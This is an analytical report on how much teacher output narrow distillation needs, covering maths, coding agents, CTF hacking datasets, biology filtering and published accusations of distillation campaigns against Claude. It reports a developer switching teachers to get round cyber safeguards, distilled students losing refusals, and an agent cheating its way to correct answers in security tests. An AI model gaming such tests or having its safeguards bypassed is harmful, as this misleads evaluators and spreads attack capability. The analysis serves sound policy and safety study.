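Students could tolerate false statements like "1 + 1 = 3" in their training examples, but not steps in the wrong order. The student trained on shuffled steps learned to use the words that go with checking one's work without learning to check it. It wrote long answers full of "wait" and "alternatively", and over 92% of them opened with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider.

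In Li and colleagues' experiment, correct solutions added 9.6 points, and wrong answers reduced that gain by 3.2 points, or a third, though Li and colleagues describe the loss as small. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, a larger follow-up by Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), found a smaller loss. A 4B model answered 3,000 problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Across several students, training only on the wrong solutions kept 94.7% of the gain in mathematics.

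Yu and colleagues also tested a 4B student on the same problems whose wrong solutions it had trained on. Its score rose from about 13% to 34.6%, nearly as high as the 36.4% it reached when trained on correct solutions. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its score should have collapsed. In another experiment, they trained an 8B student only on 444 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. It improved on other problems about as much as a student trained on 3,000 random problems. Since the 8B student had little to learn from the answers, they conclude that it learned how to break up a problem and keep a long derivation going.

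That result is weaker evidence for elicitation than it looks, because a student could still learn real methods from solutions with wrong answers. *Shape of Thought* (2025) notes that many of the steps in such solutions may be correct. Correct answers don't guarantee good data either. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), students lost 16.2 points on a mathematics benchmark when the model that wrote their training solutions had seen the answers in advance. Solutions written this way tend to state the answer early and justify it afterwards, which is a bad habit for students to copy. The check against leaked answers in *From Patches to Trajectories* guards against the same problem in coding.

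More direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who let untrained models attempt each olympiad problem up to 128 times and counted a success if any attempt was right. With between 2 and 16 tries, an untrained model matched its own one-try score after training on 17,000 solutions. So the untrained models could already solve many of these problems, but not reliably. Exceptions such as Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. It solved less than 10% of the problems even with eight tries, and training barely helped it.

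A better way of working can't supply missing facts, though. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked each reasoning step of a student distilled on medical questions, where the steps consist largely of facts. On 784 questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

### Fewer examples, more passes

Besides elicitation, datasets can be small because a student can be trained on the same examples several times. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics solutions in three ways, each for 640 steps. With 20,000 examples used once, the model scored 48.0% on AIME 2024. With 2,500 examples used eight times, which is the same amount of training data in total, it scored 61.7%. With all 20,000 used eight times, it scored 66.0%. The 2,500 repeated examples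 therefore gave 92% of the gain from repeating the full set, with an eighth of the teacher's output and an eighth of the training compute.

Yu and colleagues also found that variety mattered less than expected. Students did about as well with 500 problems and 128 teacher attempts at each as with 16,000 problems and 4 attempts at each. Using fewer problems didn't reduce the teacher's output, because it made 64,000 attempts either way.

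### Skills that depend on other skills

A narrow dataset can also fail completely if the skill depends on simpler ones that the student doesn't have. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built artificial tasks to show this in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Each example contains 64 random bits (ones and zeros). Each of the four easy tasks has its own four positions, and the network has to say whether the number of ones in them is odd or even. The hard task is to do the same for all sixteen positions together.

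Of 40 small networks trained on an equal mixture of the five tasks, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the hard task alone did, even though that task made up all of their examples and only a fifth of the mixture. The mixture probably helps because the network first learns to work out odd or even for each group of four. It then only has to combine four results, which is far easier than finding the right sixteen positions out of 64 at once.

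The authors call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to read the whole internet first. But a similar pattern appears in language models. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried many ways of adapting the 7B model Olmo3 to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best result was 1.1% starting from random parameters and 67.6% starting from the pretrained model.

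Their main question was how much information the adaptation takes. They define the complexity of a task *T* at score *δ*, given a model *θ*, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ },

or the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the score when it can use the model for free. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, was enough to take the 32B version of Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three pretrained models they tested had scored above 29.6% without help. (The 545 bytes are not 545 characters of text. The method uses the model itself for compression, so text that the model finds predictable takes up almost no space.)

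The last few points took much more information. The 32B model reached 78.4% with about 150 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as much for 6 more points. SmolLM3, a 3B model, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. This fits real distillation projects, where the first few hundred coding trajectories or thousand mathematics solutions give a large gain and each later doubling adds a little. The early gains probably come mostly from eliciting what the student already knows, and the later ones more from teaching it new things. Learning new things would also explain why 1.5B and 7B students, which have less to elicit, gained the most from the millions of examples in OpenMathReasoning.

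Michaud and colleagues found that removing parts of an existing 1B model and briefly retraining it produced a small model that predicts Python code well, and took less data than distilling a new one from scratch. Removing parts at random worked about as well, after retraining, as choosing them carefully. They found no separate set of "Python neurons" to keep. In their toy networks, removing everything that one skill didn't need often left another skill partly recoverable. A model trained for one purpose may therefore keep a good deal of ability in others.

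### Trained agents in new settings

Coding agents learn from records in one scaffold, usually in one programming language and on one kind of task. Ahmad and colleagues measured the effects of changing the scaffold and the language.

Students trained in a version of either OpenHands or SWE-agent were tested in both. In eight comparisons, students scored 0.7 to 4.6 points lower if they had trained in a different scaffold from the one used in the test. On SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, for example, a student trained in OpenHands scored 56.9%, one trained in SWE-agent scored 55.3%, and the untrained model scored 50.0%. Most of the gain carried over, but these two scaffolds give the agent similar tools, and a less familiar one might lower scores more.

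Changing the programming language mattered more. On a benchmark of 300 issues in languages other than Python, the student scored 33.5% before training, 43.1% after training on Python trajectories alone, and 57.1% after training on all nine languages. Python data gave about 40% of the full gain, though the full dataset was four times as large. When the student wrote out its reasoning before each action, it scored 33.2% after Python training, which was no gain. Scale-SWE's student, trained only on Python, did well on Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes other languages, it failed most of the tasks, and Ahmad and colleagues couldn't obtain a meaningful score.

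The evidence is mixed on whether a trained skill transfers to new kinds of tasks. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) reports that agents trained to fix bugs did well on SWE-bench but poorly on SWT-Bench, where the agent has to write a test that exposes a bug. The paper attributes this to overfitting to a narrow set of tasks. This matters in practice because more than 70% of real requests to coding agents are for something other than fixing an issue, according to a study that Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite in *Hybrid-Gym*.

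Xie and colleagues got much better transfer by choosing the training tasks differently. They looked at what agents spend their steps on and found that around 70% goes to reasoning, exploring the project and writing code, none of which requires a project that runs. They then designed four simpler exercises around those activities:

- find the function that matches a description, and add a comment to it;
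- find the code responsible for a reported issue, and write a plan for the fix there;
- find everything that a given function calls;
- rewrite a function whose contents have been removed.

The 32B Qwen 2.5 Coder trained on 4,470 successful trajectories from these exercises, mostly collected from Claude models and Qwen3-235B. None of the exercises was a complete bug fix, but the student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 32.4%. The same student reached 20.6% with SWE-Gym's 491 real bug fixes, though Hybrid-Gym had nine times as many trajectories and newer teachers. With Hybrid-Gym, the student also gained 7.9 points on SWT-Bench and 5.1 on a test of writing whole libraries.

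Students learned little that transferred from exercises that only required them to describe a fix without editing a file, gave them no project to explore, or gave them the exact text to replace. Transfer seems to depend more on whether two tasks require the same sequence of actions than on whether people would call them by the same name. A dataset with no bug fixes can therefore produce a bug-fixing agent, which makes it harder to recognise a narrow project by its subject.

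### From mathematics to other subjects

Reasoning learned in one subject can help a lot in others. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on several datasets and tested it on mathematics (AIME 2024), programming (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond).

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
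| The same, final write-ups only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Programming with full reasoning | 60.3% | 66.9% | – |
| Countdown, a number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |

Training on programming problems gave almost as high a score in mathematics as training on mathematics. Even training on Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the AIME score by 27 points. The game teaches no olympiad mathematics, so the student must have learned something more general from it, such as how to try an approach, notice that it has failed and go back.

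Earlier studies had concluded that SFT improves a model in the subject of its training data and not much elsewhere. Ren and colleagues got the same result when they stopped training after one pass through the data. With more passes, scores in other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and rose above their starting level. How narrow the student appears can therefore depend on when the developer stops training.

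Low-quality data hurt performance outside its subject. The NuminaMath solutions nearly halved the programming score without improving the mathematics score. When Li and colleagues trained a student on short solutions from the same collection, its score on an easier mathematics benchmark also fell, from 84.8% to 70.4%.

### What the student forgets

Training on good data can also weaken other abilities. Li and colleagues tested their 32B student on other skills after training it on 17,000 of R1's solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Its scores on general knowledge and science questions hardly changed, and its instruction-following score slipped from 78.7% to 77.8%. But its score on school mathematics in several languages fell from 42.3% to 33.7%, although its English mathematics had improved. With 7,000 solutions from QwQ, the multilingual score fell to 30.1% and the instruction-following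 score to 70.6%. QwQ itself scored only 19.1% and 42.5% on these tests, so the student may have picked up some of its teacher's weaknesses.

Forgetting also depends on the student. After training on the same mathematics data, Qwen3-14B followed instructions better (68.9%, up from 64.2%), while InternLM2.5, an older 20B model, got worse (46.9%, down from 51.1%). Ren and colleagues found that even strong students got worse at one thing, refusing harmful requests, and often complied after justifying it in their reasoning. The decline was much smaller when the training data contained no reasoning.

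### The same data in a weak and a strong student

An experiment by Ren and colleagues also shows how much the student contributes. They trained Qwen3-14B and InternLM2.5-20B on the same 20,480 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B, with the same default settings.

| Student | AIME 2024, before → after | Gain | AIME after Countdown instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.7% → 16.7% | 15.0 | 2.3% |
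| Qwen3-14B | 14.7% → 66.0% | 51.3 | 41.7% |

On AIME, a 30-problem exam, InternLM2.5 went from solving about half a problem to solving five, while Qwen3 went from between four and five to almost twenty. InternLM2.5 is the larger model, so size can't explain why it gained less. It improved much more on MATH500, a much easier benchmark, rising from 53.7% to 80.3%. Qwen3 gained less there, but it started at 77.8% and had less room to improve. The solutions helped InternLM2.5 with problems it could almost solve already, and few AIME problems were that close. Training on Countdown, which could only improve how it worked through problems, barely raised its AIME score.

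The teacher's output was identical in the two cases, so a provider would have counted the same number of tokens and requests. The difference came from pretraining, which for models like these takes terabytes of text and far more compute than a narrow project uses. Anyone who downloads a strong open-weight model gets that pretraining for free and only has to add the last step, a thousand solutions or a few thousand trajectories. Each better open-weight model reduces the amount of teacher output that a narrow project needs.

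## Do dangerous skills transfer as cheaply?

In 2025, researchers at Amazon made a model much better at hacking puzzles by training it on 486 trajectories, almost exactly as many as SWE-Gym had used for bug fixing. So few trajectories can help this much partly because, in both tasks, a program can check whether an attempt worked, and a student that can already code knows much of what it needs. Dangerous biology, by contrast, depends on uncommon facts and laboratory practice, and no program can check the outcome.

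### Puzzles with a checkable answer

People learning computer security practise on capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, each of which hides a short piece of text called the flag. To get it, the player might have to break a weak cipher, work out what a program does or exploit a flaw the organisers planted. These exercises suit the trajectory method because finding the flag shows that an attempt succeeded, as passing the tests does in bug fixing.

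Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, collected 658 puzzles from past competitions. Two open-weight teachers, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, solved 274 of them at least once and produced 1,006 successful trajectories. The researchers kept at most two per puzzle and dropped any over about 33,000 tokens, which left 486. The training set holds at most 16 million tokens, about three times as many as the thousand mathematics solutions in *s1*. The teachers' total output was much larger. DeepSeek-V3 made six attempts at each puzzle. If Qwen3-Coder did the same, only about one attempt in eight succeeded, and at up to 40 turns per attempt, the two models could have produced as many as 316,000 turns.

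The same team had already built a larger dataset, described in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-V3 generated its 9,464 trajectories by simulating each puzzle, including the computer's replies, instead of running it. The model used 6,188 solutions that human competitors had published. It made three attempts per solution, and about half passed the filters.

The students were three sizes of Qwen3. The researchers tested all of them in the same scaffold, on 323 puzzles from three benchmarks.

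| Student | Untrained | CTF-Dojo, 486 trajectories | Cyber-Zero, 9,464 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The 32B student solved only five more puzzles when trained on nearly twenty times as many trajectories. The smaller students gained more from the larger set, as they had in mathematics. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, though, because the Cyber-Zero trajectories were simulated and the CTF-Dojo ones were real.

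In CTF-Dojo, the 32B student's score rose in almost a straight line as the training set grew to 486 trajectories, so more of the same kind would probably have helped. Very small sets didn't always help, and the 14B student scored 19.8% after training on 100 trajectories, slightly less than before. The password-locked models in the elicitation experiments often recovered a hidden skill from a single demonstration, so the CTF-Dojo students were probably learning something new as well as using what they already knew.

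The averages also combine puzzles of very different difficulty. These are the numbers of puzzles that the 32B student solved:

| Benchmark | Level | Puzzles | Untrained | CTF-Dojo | Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Secondary school | 91 | 60 | 76 | 75 |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 9 | 20 | 26 |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Half of the gain from CTF-Dojo came from puzzles for schoolchildren. On the 40 professional puzzles, the student went from solving 2 to solving 7.

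With either dataset, the 32B student did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3, which scored 30.3% on the same puzzles. Solutions published by human experts helped the teachers in both projects, so some of what the student learned came from people, as it did in *From Patches to Trajectories*. In a test of six models, access to such solutions, where they existed, raised the average number of CTF-Dojo puzzles solved from 168 to 217.

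Training the 32B student on CTF-Dojo took at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain the 10-billion-parameter student in the first section's example. Zhuo and colleagues avoided OpenAI and Anthropic models because both companies restrict distillation, so neither company could have counted any of the requests.

### From puzzles to defended systems

A real attack is harder than a puzzle. Organisers make sure that a puzzle has a solution, players know to stop when they find the flag, and nobody is trying to detect them. Puzzles also cover different subjects from real attacks. Of the 323 test puzzles, 167 are about cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), and only 24 are about websites. CTF puzzles hardly test the abilities used in the real operations that Anthropic described in September 2026. Those operations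 often relied on stolen passwords and on deceiving people, and one suspected Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its tools whenever security software detected them.

A correct flag also doesn't show how the agent got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) criticises CTF-Dojo because a trajectory that ends with the right flag can enter the training set without anyone checking the steps. Agents sometimes take shortcuts, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a recent case from the security firm Irregular's tests of a Chinese model.

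Some benchmarks are closer to real work. In CyberGym, for example, an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software from a description. Finding new flaws is harder. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the paper that introduced CyberGym reports that agents caused 759 crashes, of which human reviewers confirmed only 9 as new flaws.

Government institutes have also tested open-weight models on longer attacks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, where an agent must carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

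In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the ExploitBench benchmark.

GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, is stronger still. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that it can build working exploits from start to finish without human help. In October, Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an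 open model.

All these tests show how much hacking ability anyone can now get by downloading a model. They measure finished models, regardless of how they were trained, so they don't show how much of that ability came from a teacher.

### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

Anthropic has also publicly accused GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China), of narrow distillation. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Zhipu's researchers had created CTF puzzles from public datasets of known vulnerabilities before the model's release, then collected solutions from another US company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

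According to Anthropic, Zhipu had first tried to use Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards made the results worse. It then moved to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model, expressly because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic attributes the campaign to Zhipu with high confidence but doesn't name the other US company or publish any of the exchanges. Anthropic presumably learned about the other model's solutions when Zhipu sent them to Claude for grading. It gives a total for Zhipu's requests in June and July but doesn't say how many, if any, belonged to the cyber campaign. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu, which is a reason to want independent evidence.

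Anthropic also does not show how much the campaign helped GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model of 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The improvement must therefore have come from later training, but distillation is only one possible form of that training.

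Z.ai credits all the gains to more RL and to artificial training environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai believes the cyber ability emerged as the company expanded RL on software development. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company also trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

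Z.ai's explanation and Anthropic's accusation could both be true, because a developer can use a teacher's solutions to prepare a model for RL and its grades as rewards. Measuring the teacher's contribution would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that outside analysts lack the developer's starting model, its private training data and the distilled data. The CTF-Dojo experiment, a small version of that comparison, makes a real gain plausible. But its student was far weaker before training than GLM-5.2, so its results are weak evidence of the gain's size.

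Zhipu seems not to have publicly answered the September accusation. In June, after outsiders suggested that GLM-5.2 owed its abilities to distillation from US models, the company didn't respond to Axios' request for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Knowledge the student never had

The best evidence on biology comes from student models that had very little of the relevant knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents that seemed related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of pretraining documents, including many harmless ones. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones in unrelated subjects.

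The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific text about these topics for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens counting both passes through the text. This restored little of it in the filtered models. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps. In this study, one such safeguard quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on Wikipedia text, though the same text had no effect on the filtered models' biological knowledge.

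This fits the distinction between elicitation and acquisition. The earlier safeguards only hide knowledge the model still has, while a model trained on filtered data has to learn it, which takes far more text.

But the experiment stopped at 300 million tokens, so it doesn't show how much teacher output a dangerous biological skill requires. The models might have learned the skill with more text. 300 million tokens is also not much by the standards of coding, where SERA's larger training set held up to 830 million. The text came from scientific papers rather than a teacher's explanations, which might have taught the same facts either more or less efficiently. The students were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train them to compete with the best models of their size.

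The test also measured knowledge, not practical ability. It used multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological threats, a common stand-in for the dangerous facts. In the original set of questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without reading them. Even then, filtered models often scored higher after training on deliberately false biology text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text made the models better at guessing, even though it taught them few correct facts.

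Filtered models could still use a relevant passage when the researchers gave them one, so filtering removes what a model remembers but doesn't stop it from understanding new material. That ability matters less for practical biology, because laboratory work depends on physical skill and on noticing when an experiment is going wrong, and people often don't write these things down. A teacher's text can contain only what the teacher can put into words, and no flag or test suite shows which of its answers would work in a laboratory.

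Most open-weight models, unlike the filtered ones, probably learned some of this material in pretraining, unless their developers removed it. A small dataset might then be enough to bring it out. *Deep Ignorance* shows that some knowledge takes a lot of training to add, but not how many existing models lack it.

### Dangerous ability from harmless data

A student model may gain dangerous skills from training data that has little to do with them. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model "can help achieve dangerous capabilities" in biology and cybersecurity, even when the training exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic argues that general reasoning affects performance on almost every task, so a student that learns to reason better also improves in areas nobody targeted. Anthropic's report doesn't describe the experiment,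 the student, the amount of data or the size of the gain.

Other published results support part of this explanation. Ren and colleagues' student model got much better at graduate-level science after training on mathematics, though science questions don't test dangerous ability. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 offers similar support, but it describes RL rather than distillation, and if Axios is right about the cyber tasks, the training data weren't unrelated.

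*Cyber-Zero* reports contrary evidence. It tested two SWE-smith students, which had trained only on bug fixes, on hacking puzzles. The 32B student scored 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size, and the 7B student solved none. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skill in software engineering doesn't transfer to cybersecurity.

That conclusion may be too strong. In its attempts, the 7B student often failed to follow basic instructions, so its score is a poor measure of what it knew. After training on the Cyber-Zero trajectories, the 32B coding student rose to 26.3%, close to the 27.9% that the general model reached with the same training. The bug-fixing data had probably tied the student to one way of working without destroying much of its underlying ability. Exchanges that cover many kinds of tasks, like those in Anthropic's claim, might not restrict a student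 in this way.

Harmless data could also help a student use knowledge it already has. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites a large set of security tests, CAIBench, in which models' knowledge of security didn't translate into an ability to attack or defend. If such a model fails because it lacks planning and persistence, it could learn those from bug fixes or mathematics. But results from the filtered models suggest that reasoning practice wouldn't supply facts missing from its pretraining.

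A gain of this kind may also show only that the student became more willing to answer, since a student that stops refusing dangerous questions will score higher on a test of dangerous ability even if it has learned nothing new. Ren and colleagues found that training on worked reasoning made students refuse fewer harmful requests, and Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from it. Anthropic hasn't said whether its research separated ability from willingness.

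## Why do real extraction campaigns use so many more requests?

SWE-smith's student gained 33 points on SWE-bench Verified from 5,016 trajectories, while Anthropic's published counts for Chinese companies' distillation of Claude total more than 200 million exchanges. Part of the difference is that trajectories and exchanges are different units. Much of the rest probably comes from other work the companies gave Claude, such as cleaning data and writing tasks.

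### The published counts

In February 2026, Anthropic named three companies but gave no dates for their campaigns. In September, it published dated figures for five. The daily averages below are the totals divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Skills and uses that Anthropic named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 2026 | 150,000 | – | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
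| Moonshot | Before February 2026 | 3.4 million | – | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Before February 2026 | 13 million | – | Coding agents, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Coding sessions, conversations, judging answers |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Agents, software engineering, kernel development, long tasks |
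| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning, answering customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning, hacking, cleaning and grading data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning, answering customers |

DeepSeek's July total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent its requests in two weeks and Moonshot in three months, so DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. On an average day that July, DeepSeek sent nearly six times as many requests as its entire February total.

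The totals also depend on which traffic Anthropic attributes to a company. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure, for May to July, is at least 122 million higher. Even at Alibaba's peak rate, which Anthropic put at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, another 122 million would take more than 40 days, but only 37 days of the period remained when the June letter became public. Either the first count ended well before the letter became public, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed.

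On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published their own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Its list of six companies leaves out Xiaomi and adds StepFun. The advisory also covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so Anthropic's counts leave out part of what these companies collected. It lists more skills too. DeepSeek sought legal work and creative writing as well as reasoning, Moonshot sought mathematics and software engineering, and Alibaba sought customer service and image creation. The agencies put the total since late 2024 at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is too vague to check against Anthropic's figures.

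Some of the advisory's dates don't fit together. It lists twelve US models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out after R1's release in January 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the period had ended. DeepSeek released updated versions of both V3 and R1 during 2025, which could explain part of the list.

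### Trajectories as exchanges

SWE-smith's 5,016 trajectories amount to roughly 100,000 to 300,000 exchanges if each contains 20 to 60. They actually average 29 steps, which gives about 145,000 exchanges, almost the same as DeepSeek's February total. Alibaba's 151 million is still 500 to 1,500 times as large as the estimates for SWE-smith. Including discarded attempts raises SWE-smith's total to about 520,000 exchanges and reduces the ratio to 290.

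But SWE-smith is small by the standards of 2026. NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a research dataset, contains about 18 million teacher turns. Several of the campaigns are no bigger than that. MiniMax's February total was smaller, and Moonshot collected not much more in three months.

A very large training set for agents could account even for Alibaba's total. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, puts the size of SFT datasets at around a million prompts. (Lambert helped build Olmo, a family of open models from Ai2.) Suppose every prompt were a task for an agent, each attempt took 50 exchanges and one attempt in three succeeded. Collecting one success per prompt would then take

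10⁶ × 50 × 3 = 1.5 × 10⁸ exchanges,

or 150 million. Real datasets also include many questions that take a single exchange, so this is probably too high for one dataset. However, Anthropic believes that Alibaba used the data for three successive versions of its Qwen models.

Converting exchanges to tokens is harder. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. For comparison, Olmo 3's SFT dataset has 20 billion.

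If most of the exchanges were steps in an agent's work, that estimate counts the same text many times. In the SWE-smith trajectories that SERA's developers measured, an average request covered about 22,000 tokens, which is within Lambert's range. Only about 900 of those tokens were new, including about 220 written by the teacher. At those rates, the two campaigns' 16.4 million exchanges would yield about 15 billion tokens of distinct text, of which Claude would have written 3.6 billion. Claude's replies in the campaigns may have been much longer, especially if the replies included its reasoning. Still, the usable training data could be less than a tenth of Lambert's estimate. The agencies' figure of "billions of tokens" could also be right if the agencies counted only what the models wrote.

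### What else the requests were for

Interconnects' *The distillation panic* distinguishes between using a stronger model to transfer a particular skill, as SWE-smith did, and using it to produce and check data throughout the later stages of training. The companies in Anthropic's reports did both, and their request totals include both.

Zhipu is the clearest example. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to it over ten days in June, and most of them cleaned data that Zhipu had already collected. One cleaning step accounted for 770,609 of them. Claude also scored and filtered Zhipu's training data, so a single finished example may have taken several requests to write, clean and grade it. Xiaomi had Claude judge answers, turn long conversations into cleaner ones, and write both sides of imagined conversations between a developer and a model. Interconnects describes most distillation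 as processing of this kind, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

Other requests created tasks for RL. In February, Anthropic wrote that such campaigns sometimes aim to generate tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practise on. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and Alibaba used it to help develop RL environments. Creating tasks can take many requests. Scale-SWE used 200,000 or more agent runs to write its tasks. At 35 requests per run, that would be at least 7 million exchanges, twice Zhipu's total.

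Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to answer their own customers. Moonshot is known to have forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days. At that rate, it would have forwarded about 2.8 million from May to July, or an eighth of its total requests for those months. Anthropic gives no such figure for DeepSeek. The number of forwarded requests depended on customer demand, not on how much data a student model needed.

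The companies' own programmers probably made some of the requests too. NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for internal software development. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude for research on model design. Neither source separates this everyday use from data collection.

Both sources also document that the companies wanted several skills at once, and each skill may need its own examples. A company may also want to collect data again when a better teacher appears. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

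The reports contain less evidence about failed attempts. Anthropic mentions filtering but doesn't say what share of outputs any company discarded. Among research projects, SWE-smith kept 28% of its attempts, while the best results in *SWE-Prime* used about 5%. If the companies were that selective, discarded attempts could explain a large part of their totals.

The reports also don't consider how good the students already were, which could matter a great deal. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models in 2026 have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. A student that close to its teacher has few easy gains left, and SWE-smith's data had barely helped even Qwen 3. In SERA's experiments, each doubling of the data added about 2.5 points. At that rate, a thousand times as much data (ten doublings) would add 25 points, and probably fewer as the gains shrink. A company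 trying to match the best models may therefore need far more data than an academic team trying to improve a weak one.

### Does volume show how much distillation helped?

The US agencies write that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development. But a total that includes customer requests, data cleaning and software development mostly shows that Claude was useful to these companies, and is poor evidence of how much a student learned from its teacher.

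Sokhansanj argued in July that the link between the number of exchanges and a model's strength looked weak, because DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February report yet makes some of China's strongest models. Anthropic later reported 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek, which makes it a less convincing example, though those exchanges came too late to explain its earlier models. DeepSeek could also have used other teachers heavily while making few requests to Claude, and the agencies list GPT, Gemini and Grok models among its teachers.

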